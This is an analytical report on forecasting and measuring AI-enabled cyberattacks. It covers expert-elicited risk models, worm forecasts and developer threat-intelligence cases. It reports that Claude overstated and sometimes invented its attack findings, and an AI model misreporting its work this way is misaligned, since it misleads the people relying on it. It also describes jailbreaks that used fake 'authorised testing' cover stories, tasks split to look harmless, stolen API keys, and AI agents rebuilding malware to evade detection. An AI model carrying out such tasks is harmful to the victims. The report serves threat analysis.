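These inputs are less reliable than they look. The team started with an assumed 700 ransomware groups and filtered them by group size, victim size, type of extortion and method of entry, which left about 10, with the team's range running from 1 to 40. Records of failed attacks hardly exist, so the team estimated the number of attempts in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and chose 200. The figure of 350 assumes that about 10 percent of attacks succeed. With the team's final success rate of 6.4 percent, the same calculation gives almost 550.

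### Linking the scores to the attacks

The fourth step is to choose the test scores. Murray and colleagues looked at more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay people for reporting flaws.

The team then assigned a benchmark to each factor that AI might change. It used BountyBench for the number of gangs, the number of attempts, and the chances of getting in, running code and gaining privileges. It used Cybench for movement through the network, encryption, whether the victim pays the ransom, and the size of the damage. Some of these links are weak. For example, the team chose Cybench for ransom payment because it includes cryptography tasks, and better encryption might put more pressure on the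 victim. The team admits that neither benchmark is ideal.

In the fifth step, experts estimate what the benchmark scores mean for real attacks. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team asked each one to imagine an AI that could solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate, for example, the gang's chance of getting into a company with its help. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Each expert did this for ten factors at five difficulty levels, which made 50 sets of estimates. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and gave a second round of estimates.

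The team also had to place real models on this scale of difficulty, but models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best agent on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would take the total past 113. The calculation therefore counts 12 easy tasks that the agent hadn't solved and leaves out the three hard ones that it had.

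The last step combines the estimates using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which setting one value, here the benchmark score, changes the values that depend on it. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

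Because human experts are slow and expensive, the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. For the other eight scenarios, the team used only the model. The table shows the baseline for the ransomware scenario and some of the simulated experts' estimates, with the most likely value first and the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
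|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of moving through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |

For the best AI of late 2025, the most likely total was $103 million a year, with a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For the strongest AI, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. These most likely totals are the peaks of very lopsided distributions whose averages are much higher, whereas the baseline of $102 million is a product of single best guesses. The similarity between $103 million and the baseline therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

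The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 percent lower.

The human experts also disagreed with each other, mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more as the imagined AI got better. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Other disagreements were about how crime works, and a better hacking test would not settle those. Several experts argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to joining the ransomware business. LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin,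 and AI doesn't help with that. Other experts thought newcomers could do without partners by reusing old ransomware code.

The simulated experts forecast that late-2025 AI would increase harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by hobbyists had the largest increase, even though neither benchmark tests phishing. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated experts' tendency to give ranges that were too narrow. They advise against basing decisions on any of the exact numbers.

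Experts expect large increases even though the RAND trial, with models from the same period, found no clear uplift. They were considering a skilled gang instead of novices, and small improvements multiply. If AI raised the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the harm per success and the chance of completing each of five tactics by 10 percent, the expected harm would be 1.1⁸, or 2.1, times as high. A trial with 157 people has almost no chance of detecting a 10 percent improvement.

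### A worked forecast

A simplified example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how such a model produces something that incident data could contradict. Suppose the best available model's score on some benchmark rises from 20 to 60 percent, and experts estimate how this changes one type of attack:

| Factor (invented numbers) | Score of 20% | Score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 40 | 50 |
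| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 60 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of getting in | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of moving through the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of stealing the data | 25% | 25% |
| Overall chance of success | 5% | 7.5% |
| **Successful attacks per year** | **100** | **225** |

The forecast is that successful attacks will rise from 100 to 225 a year. Suppose the simulation gives a 90 percent range of 130 to 450. If investigators established that only 110 attacks of this type had succeeded in a year when the gangs had full use of the model, that would contradict the forecast.

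Investigators learn about only some attacks. If they learn of one in three, a rise from 100 attacks to 225 would raise the number of known cases from about 33 to 75. But known cases would also reach 75 if attacks stayed at 100 and investigators improved enough to learn of three in four. The count of known cases is therefore a good test only if someone can estimate the share of attacks that becomes known.

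A forecast could get the total number of successful attacks right even if its reasoning was wrong. If the gangs made 4,500 attempts and still succeeded 5 percent of the time, there would be 225 successful attacks, but the model would not have made any single attack more likely to work. To test whether the model made attacks more likely to work, investigators need the success rate per attempt. If that rate stayed at 5 percent, the experts were wrong about what the higher score meant.

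### Objections to the method

Two benchmarks are a thin basis for estimating everything from the number of criminals to the size of ransoms. Some of the experts said the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate. SaferAI's team agrees that this is probably the main limitation of its approach and says it is adding other evidence, including cyber ranges, transcripts of models' test runs, and incident trackers. Ranges should help estimate movement through a network, which neither benchmark covers well. Incident trackers would help estimate the numbers of gangs and attempts, but incidents used to build the estimates can't also serve as an independent check on them.

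Critics also object to multiplying the factors as if they were independent. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on security. SaferAI's risk models include neither effect. They also assume that attackers can get around all safeguards. The critics would prefer to describe a new AI model to experts and ask directly how much damage it will do, so that the experts can take such reactions into account. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that with a broad question each expert may be imagining a different situation. It would like to try both methods and compare the results, which seems right because a large gap would show that the detailed risk model had left out something important.

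*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when a model's risk becomes unacceptable. They criticise many developers' thresholds for relying only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios. A network could combine test results with evidence about attackers, and developers could update it as new evidence came in. They illustrate this with phishing, considering more convincing messages, better personalisation, automated infrastructure and higher volume, as well as how AI helps defenders. They don't propose a specific threshold, so real incidents can't yet show whether they are right.

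### GovAI's forecast about worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, used both detailed and direct questions to study a rarer kind of attack: worms, which are malware that spreads from machine to machine on its own. They estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that damaged data in 2017, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

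Both worms used exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. A group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both attacks followed within two months. Halstead and Righetti, of the research centre GovAI, treat this as a natural experiment. Once attackers had what they call an "elite exploit", the rest of the attack was comparatively easy. Such an exploit spreads without any action by the user, gives the attacker extensive control, and works against widely used software.

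The leak is unusually good evidence because it shows what actually happened after a capability became available. But it is a single case, and since states have carried out the major worm attacks of recent years, it is weaker evidence of what moderately skilled individuals would do with the same exploits. Individuals did, however, regularly release worms between 1998 and 2005.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in waves of 17 to 21 respondents. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which a study finds that AI enables 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they were to assume the model was open-weight and had no safeguards.

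With that capability, the median estimated probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total expected damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A separate calculation, which multiplied attackers' capability, their willingness and the likely damage, implied that the capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone.

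The authors, the median expert and the median superforecaster broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report before answering. They disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release such a worm, and about what mid-level attackers could do.

The survey also asked about keeping the model closed and protected by safeguards, and about giving trusted defenders four months with it before releasing it openly. The median respondents expected either precaution to reduce the risk, but they disagreed about how much.

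A year without a major worm would not refute this forecast. The forecast applies only if AI provides the assumed uplift and attackers can use it freely, and Halstead and Righetti don't think both conditions had been met when they published, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. Even if both had been met, a quiet year would be weak evidence against the forecast. If the uplift raised the probability of a $10 billion worm from 3 to 9 percent a year (invented numbers again), 91 percent of years would still have no such worm, compared with 97 percent without the uplift, so it could take decades to tell the difference.

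The respondents also forecast when AI would reach this level. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Mythos was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would already provide the assumed uplift. The respondents seem to have underestimated how fast capabilities would improve, but that is weak evidence about whether they were right about the damage.

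### Comparing the forecasts with incidents

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between any of these forecasts and later incidents. SaferAI says it has not yet validated its models against incident data but plans to, and would welcome help from people who have such data.

Murray and colleagues checked whether their baseline was plausible. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of their ten gangs, victims would pay about $600 million in ransoms a year, which is fairly close to an estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests the baseline isn't wildly wrong, but it doesn't test how much a higher benchmark score increases the harm, which matters most here.

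Testing that part would be difficult even with good records. The ransomware scenario has 128 successful attacks a year. The team cites one count of about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first three months of 2025, or 10,000 a year at that rate. If AI doubled the number of attacks in the scenario and changed nothing else, the total would rise by about 1 percent, too little to notice. To see the change, investigators would have to record the sizes of the victim and the gang, how the gang got in, whether it both stole and encrypted data, and which AI model it used, if any.

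Aguirre and colleagues recommend that threat-intelligence teams and AI developers build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. For now, the developers hold much of the evidence about what attackers asked their models to do, and they publish some of it as accounts of individual operations.

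## Developers' reports on individual operations

An attacker who uses a hosted AI model leaves traces in the operating company's telemetry (its logs of how people use the product). Since 2024, developers have used some of these traces to publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe attackers' identity, methods and targets. These reports give the closest view of which tasks attackers give to AI and which they do themselves, but each developer sees only the part of an operation that used its own product.

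### How developers find attackers and what they see

One method starts from known attackers. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the company was tracking more than 300 hacking groups and had identified infrastructure they used. It shared this information with OpenAI, which could then look for the same groups among its own users. This method can't find an attacker nobody has noticed before.

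The other method starts from suspicious behaviour in the logs. A single request is rarely enough to establish malicious intent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or malicious depending on the context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns across many requests. This makes heavy users easier to catch than light ones, and some attackers seem to know it. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who used temporary email addresses to open accounts for one-off sessions.

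What the developer can see depends on how the attacker uses the model. In a chat, the logs contain the attacker's questions and the model's answers, but not what the attacker did with the answers. When the model works as an agent, it runs commands itself, so the logs also contain those commands, their results, and the time of each step. The developer can therefore follow an intrusion almost as it happens.

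Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe intrusions in far more detail than those from 2024, partly because attackers had begun using agents. Earlier attackers may have broken into networks with a chatbot's advice without the developer ever finding out.

Developers also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models. OpenAI found a group of Chinese-language accounts asking ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but could not tell whether they went ahead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in one operation. If they run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can't see any of that activity. A year in which one company detects little misuse could therefore mean that attackers have switched to other models.

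The logs also show little of what happens to victims. They may show stolen files passing through the model, but they seldom show whether the victim paid a ransom or how long recovery took. Attackers' claims in the logs may be false. In one romance scam, OpenAI inferred from the scammers' messages that they might be making thousands of dollars a day, but said it could not verify this.

### State hackers trying out chatbots

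Microsoft and OpenAI published their first joint findings on 14 February 2024. They covered five state-affiliated groups, whose accounts OpenAI had closed.

| Group | Affiliation | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; text for phishing emails; understanding published flaws |
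| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Phishing emails; app and web code; ways for malware to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; looking up intelligence agencies; fixing code |

Most of this activity was preparation for an attack. Microsoft saw a few requests about what to do inside a network, but it compared much of Salmon Typhoon's activity to using a search engine. Neither company had found a significant attack that used the models they were monitoring.

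OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concludes that the models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. OpenAI noted that this matched an earlier test, in which it and outside security experts found that GPT-4 added little to what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools. This is an early case of a developer comparing a test with real misuse.

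The agreement is weak evidence that the test was accurate. The groups were still exploring a new technology and may have used it lightly because they hadn't yet learned what it could do. The sample was also limited to groups Microsoft already knew, and OpenAI judged both sides of the comparison.

By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams and propaganda rather than hacking. Its report that month describes three hacking cases, which differ in how firmly OpenAI could connect its users to real attacks.

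The connection was strongest for the Chinese-language accounts that asked about DeepSeek. One of them was registered with an email address that other researchers said had also sent phishing messages. Some of the code the group worked on resembled malware that two security firms were tracking. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks.

A group of Korean-language accounts resembled the people behind a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. But OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in that campaign, and it could not independently establish who the users were.

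In the third case, a Russian-speaking developer was building malware to steal passwords and control other people's computers. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's models didn't run any of the tools, and the company could not verify what happened outside its platform.

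OpenAI found no new offensive capabilities in any of the three cases. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat-intelligence engineering team, summed up the year's cases as "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*.

OpenAI's standard is whether the model gave attackers something they couldn't have got from public sources. A model that gave them nothing new could still cause a lot of harm, for instance by letting a gang write malware in a tenth of the time. In the Chinese-language case, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) lists likely advantages such as fewer language errors, faster routine coding, and quicker fixes when something failed. These gains are small, but they could still raise the number of attacks.

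OpenAI's February 2026 report covers scams, propaganda and an apparent attempt to deceive American officials and policy analysts, but no intrusions. The next report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers only propaganda. Neither helps check the hacking scores of the much stronger models OpenAI released that year.

### The August 2025 extortion case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, whom the company tracks as GTG-2002, who used the AI coding tool Claude Code to steal data from organisations and then threatened to publish it unless they paid. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

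The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside networks, and disguised malware as ordinary Microsoft software. It decided which data to take, read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

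Anthropic has described the human's role in this case in two rather different ways. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat-intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, contrasting the case with a newer, more autonomous one, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" and that the attacker had begun with already compromised remote-access connections. Both descriptions can be true if Claude carried out work at every stage while a person directed it, but someone who read only the interview would probably overestimate how much Claude did alone.

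The evidence is Anthropic's own record of the accounts, and Anthropic didn't name the model version. The instruction file, attack summary and ransom note it printed are simulated examples, so outsiders can't examine the originals. Anthropic says Claude extracted sensitive information from several of the 17 organisations, including a defence contractor and a financial institution, but its use of the word "potentially" leaves some doubt about how many lost data. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid a ransom.

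### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The newer case was a September 2025 campaign against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the campaign GTG-1002 and attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built a framework that broke each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and passed them to several copies of Claude. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes other attackers using this kind of deception. Anthropic says it eventually detected the sustained activity and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

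The framework relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools. The attackers themselves built mainly the software that connected those tools to Claude and kept track of each attack. People still made the main decisions, including whether to use stolen passwords. In its public summary, Anthropic puts the number of these decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign.

Anthropic bases its estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak, the framework made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human could type them. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files instead of writing explanations for someone to read.

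This is good evidence that software was driving the work, but a figure of 80 or 90 percent depends on what is counted. Anthropic's timings for two stages of the attack imply that people did between about 1 and 14 percent of the work, measured in hours. Their share would be even smaller if measured by requests, but nearly all of it if measured by important decisions. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, so the estimate is best read as "most of the hands-on work".

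Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Most hacking tests are a poor measure of a model's tendency to claim success falsely. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a false claim counts only as a failed attempt. An attacker in a real network has no grader to check the model's claims, and may waste hours on a false lead or set off an alarm with a password that never worked. Two models with the same score could therefore differ a lot in how useful they are to an attacker.

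### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security researchers doubted the report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) collects some of their reactions. The main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a cybersecurity expert, thought Anthropic had left them out to avoid being challenged. He also expected existing defences to detect the open-source tools the attackers had used. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer.

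Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, because it suggests that Claude is powerful and the report recommends AI for defence. But Anthropic also admitted that spies had tricked Claude into attacking governments and companies. It also admitted that Claude had invented some of its results, which a company making up an advertisement would probably have left out.

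The academics interviewed in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly accepted that something like the reported attack had happened but disagreed about how to describe it. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90 percent figure. She thought that people had supervised the critical decisions and that ordinary scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible, including the AI's invented findings and the small number of successful break-ins, but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial but said critics who focused on this were missing the point, which was that the AI had largely coordinated them by itself.

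Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered its critics point by point. The day after publication, it corrected its public summary, which had given the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. The full report already had the lower figure. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026), a study of 832 banned accounts, added that the GTG-1002 attackers had used 30 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Many attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk had used about as many, but it gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because of how the AI had linked the steps. This fits what Wilkes said and also supports the critics who found the individual techniques ordinary.

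Without the missing indicators, other organisations can't easily confirm Anthropic's account of the targets, the number of break-ins or the attribution to China. Anthropic says it shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, so some people outside the company may be able to check parts of its account, but the public can't. Even full indicators wouldn't settle the dispute over how autonomously the AI acted. A server log shows that a command arrived, and its timing may suggest automation, but only Anthropic's records show what the human operators approved.

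### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's next large collection of cases covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes hacking as well as other misuse, such as propaganda and biological cases. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for most of the hacking cases. The lack of such indicators was the main complaint about its GTG-1002 report.

According to the collection, its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity Anthropic has found. They show what some attackers have managed to do with AI, but they can't show how often attackers succeed.

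Anthropic found no malicious hacking activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The only misuse case involving either model was distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Safeguards, limited access or missed detections could each explain the lack of hacking cases, so the collection provides almost no evidence on whether Mythos's very high test scores predict real harm.

At least one group wanted a stronger model and couldn't get it. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. In one of those intrusions, it took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. It then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing API keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid model. Over about four days, it attacked roughly thirty AI companies in similar ways. The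 group said it wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

#### GTG-20006: Russian espionage

Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with Russian state espionage, based on its targets, its methods and public reporting. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz". The targets were mostly Ukrainian and European government and defence organisations, along with companies that make military drones.

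The group used AI at every stage, from finding targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In the most unusual part of the operation, AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until they couldn't. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to recognise a piece of malware, because the attacker has to make a new version. Anthropic thinks AI could remove that advantage, "at least in theory". A person chose each target and otherwise stepped in mostly to improve the automated routines.

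The group copied mail from at least eight organisations and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. The attackers compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to reach guests. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report on this method in July 2026, which provides some outside evidence.

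Press coverage made the campaign sound more successful than the evidence supports. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic says only that it identified more than 20 as targets in the group's planning, scanning and live operations.

#### GTG-50014: data theft for extortion

GTG-50014 covers several criminal groups that Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. A second automated search collected stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Together, the two searches supplied the logins for most of the confirmed break-ins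 linked to that operator.

The criminals often gave the AI a general goal, such as getting data out of a system, and left it to work out how. They didn't always understand the networks they were in. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, the criminals went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider.

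Some of the claims come only from the criminals. For example, Anthropic reports that they claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

The criminals also stole AI keys from victims and used one of them to run further attacks for about three weeks. An attacker with a stolen key gets free computing power, and the activity appears in the developer's logs under an innocent customer's name. The method that starts from known attackers' accounts will probably miss this activity, so the developer has to notice that the customer's behaviour has changed.

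#### GTG-10007: students looking for unknown flaws

The members of GTG-10007 were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and at least two were undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The operation's targets included foreign governments. Anthropic calls it espionage but doesn't say that the Chinese state directed it.

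The group had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, with little supervision. Claude examined a product's software, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's own lab. One of these routines produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. Anthropic says the group confirmed several flaws in one major security product, but does not say it confirmed all of the possible ones.

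Anthropic saw the group try to break into the same kinds of equipment at several government organisations, but it doesn't report that any of those attempts succeeded. The group did get student data from an education company, access to a retailer's live systems, and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. The group's work on unknown flaws is the strongest sign of skill in the collection, but Anthropic doesn't connect it to any particular theft.

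#### GTG-50029: a lone hacktivist

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker gained internal access to at least 14. The campaign lasted a month and used only stolen API keys, which the attacker rotated so that the traffic blended in with the key owners' own.

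AI agents did much of the scanning, reviewed code and checked each other's findings. The attacker and Claude also developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular system for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions, and an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data in total. The attacker combined some of this data with data from older breaches and built a dark web site where anyone could look up people connected to the targeted political movement.

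### Skill, autonomy and success

These cases are evidence that a few people can now do the work of many. They are weaker evidence for Anthropic's broader conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. GTG-20006 appears to be a state espionage operation, and the students in GTG-10007 had relevant training. The hacktivist is the best example of a newcomer made dangerous by AI, but Anthropic doesn't report what that person could do without AI. Anthropic's statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgement.

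This also helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic sounded so different in late 2025. OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers anything new and found that they didn't, while Anthropic looked at speed, scale and depth and found large changes. Even so, Anthropic says its 2026 cases involved familiar kinds of attack, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. The companies were also describing different uses of AI. The ChatGPT users in OpenAI's October cases mostly wanted help with text and code, whereas Claude Code ran whole stages of the attacks that Anthropic described.

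Several of the most serious compromises in the collection came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more autonomy didn't always mean more harm. According to Anthropic, autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper and easier to run in parallel, which makes less valuable targets worth attacking.

The cases also contain something close to success rates, which are rare in public records of attacks:

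| Operation | Organisations targeted | Success reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | No count | At least 17 potentially affected |
| GTG-1002 | Roughly 30 | A handful of intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 | Mail taken from at least 8 |
| GTG-50014 | No count | Several companies breached, and through them many of their customers |
| GTG-10007 | Roughly 50 | Data or system access gained at three organisations |
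| GTG-50029 | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

The gap between the hacktivist's 33 percent and the Chinese state group's 15 percent or so isn't enough to conclude that AI got better at hacking between September 2025 and the spring of 2026. Political parties' websites may be much easier to break into than the systems of large technology companies, and a "target" can be anything from a name on a planning list to a network under attack. Anthropic also doesn't name the model version used in any single operation, so nobody can match these rates with test scores. Anthropic chose notable cases, and a campaign that fails everywhere is less likely to be notable, so the rates are probably higher than those of AI-assisted campaigns in general.

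## Security firms' evidence from victims and attackers' machines

Security firms usually investigate attacks without the AI developers' logs. They work from victims' networks, captured malware, and sometimes files that attackers left exposed on the internet. This lets them find attackers whom no developer has caught, including people who run open-weight models on their own machines. But they first have to establish that the attacker used AI.

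### How investigators recognise AI

The best evidence is the attacker's own files. AI coding tools log what the user typed, and programs that run AI agents record each target and step. With these files, an investigator can read what the attacker asked for and often see which model did the work. But some of these files belong to companies that test their clients' security with permission, and attackers careless enough to expose their files may not be typical. The model also writes part of the record, and Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its successes in the 2025 espionage campaign.

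Malware that contacts a model while it runs is nearly as convincing, because its code contains the instructions to the model. PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET discovered, infects Android phones. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), it converts the phone's screen contents to text and sends this to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite along with a goal. The model replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and a screen position, and the malware carries it out. The code shows what the malware was designed to do, but not that it harmed many people, and Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store. Hacking scores have little bearing on this malware, since it uses the model to find buttons on a screen.

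Traces of AI in the code of ordinary malware are weaker evidence. Google found such traces in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM contains 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time, which are useless except as harmless-looking filler. CANFAIL contains comments explaining which blocks of code do nothing, which a human author trying to disguise malware would be unlikely to add. But an attacker can delete such comments, and someone who wrote a program by hand can ask a model to tidy it up. Investigators can therefore rarely tell from these traces which model the attacker used or how much of the work it did.

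Speed alone is the weakest evidence of AI use, because ordinary attack scripts also work faster than people. Speed is stronger evidence when the attacker reacts to surprises, for example by trying a different approach seconds after an unfamiliar error message, because a script can only do what its author planned for. Even then, as in the GTG-1002 case, timing doesn't show what people approved.

### Google's changing assessments

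Google has more kinds of evidence than most security firms. It can read Gemini's logs, its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for victims, and its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks hacking groups. GTIG has published regular assessments of how hackers use AI since January 2025, when it still saw AI mainly as a productivity aid for them.

Google reported the first big change in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). It wrote that attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Google called this shift a new phase of AI abuse. Some of the malware could change its behaviour while running.

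The next edition, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026, was more restrained. It again describes productivity gains in reconnaissance, manipulating people and developing malware, and refers to "offensive proofs of concept". Google didn't withdraw its claim about novel malware, but such malware apparently wasn't yet common enough to dominate a summary of the last quarter of 2025.

In May 2026, Google described a transition to "industrial-scale application" of AI and reported its first case of a zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use the exploit on a large scale. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, but it required a valid login. Google worked with the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

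Google has "high confidence" that AI helped the criminals both find the flaw and build the exploit. The script had explanatory notes like those in a textbook, and it gave the flaw a severity score that the model had made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but they are little help in determining who found the flaw. Google argues that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, which conventional scanning tools tend to miss. The programmers of the flawed tool had written in an exception that contradicted their own login rules. But people can also find such mistakes by reading code, so the evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker than the evidence that it wrote the script. Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, so it had no logs that could show how they found the flaw.

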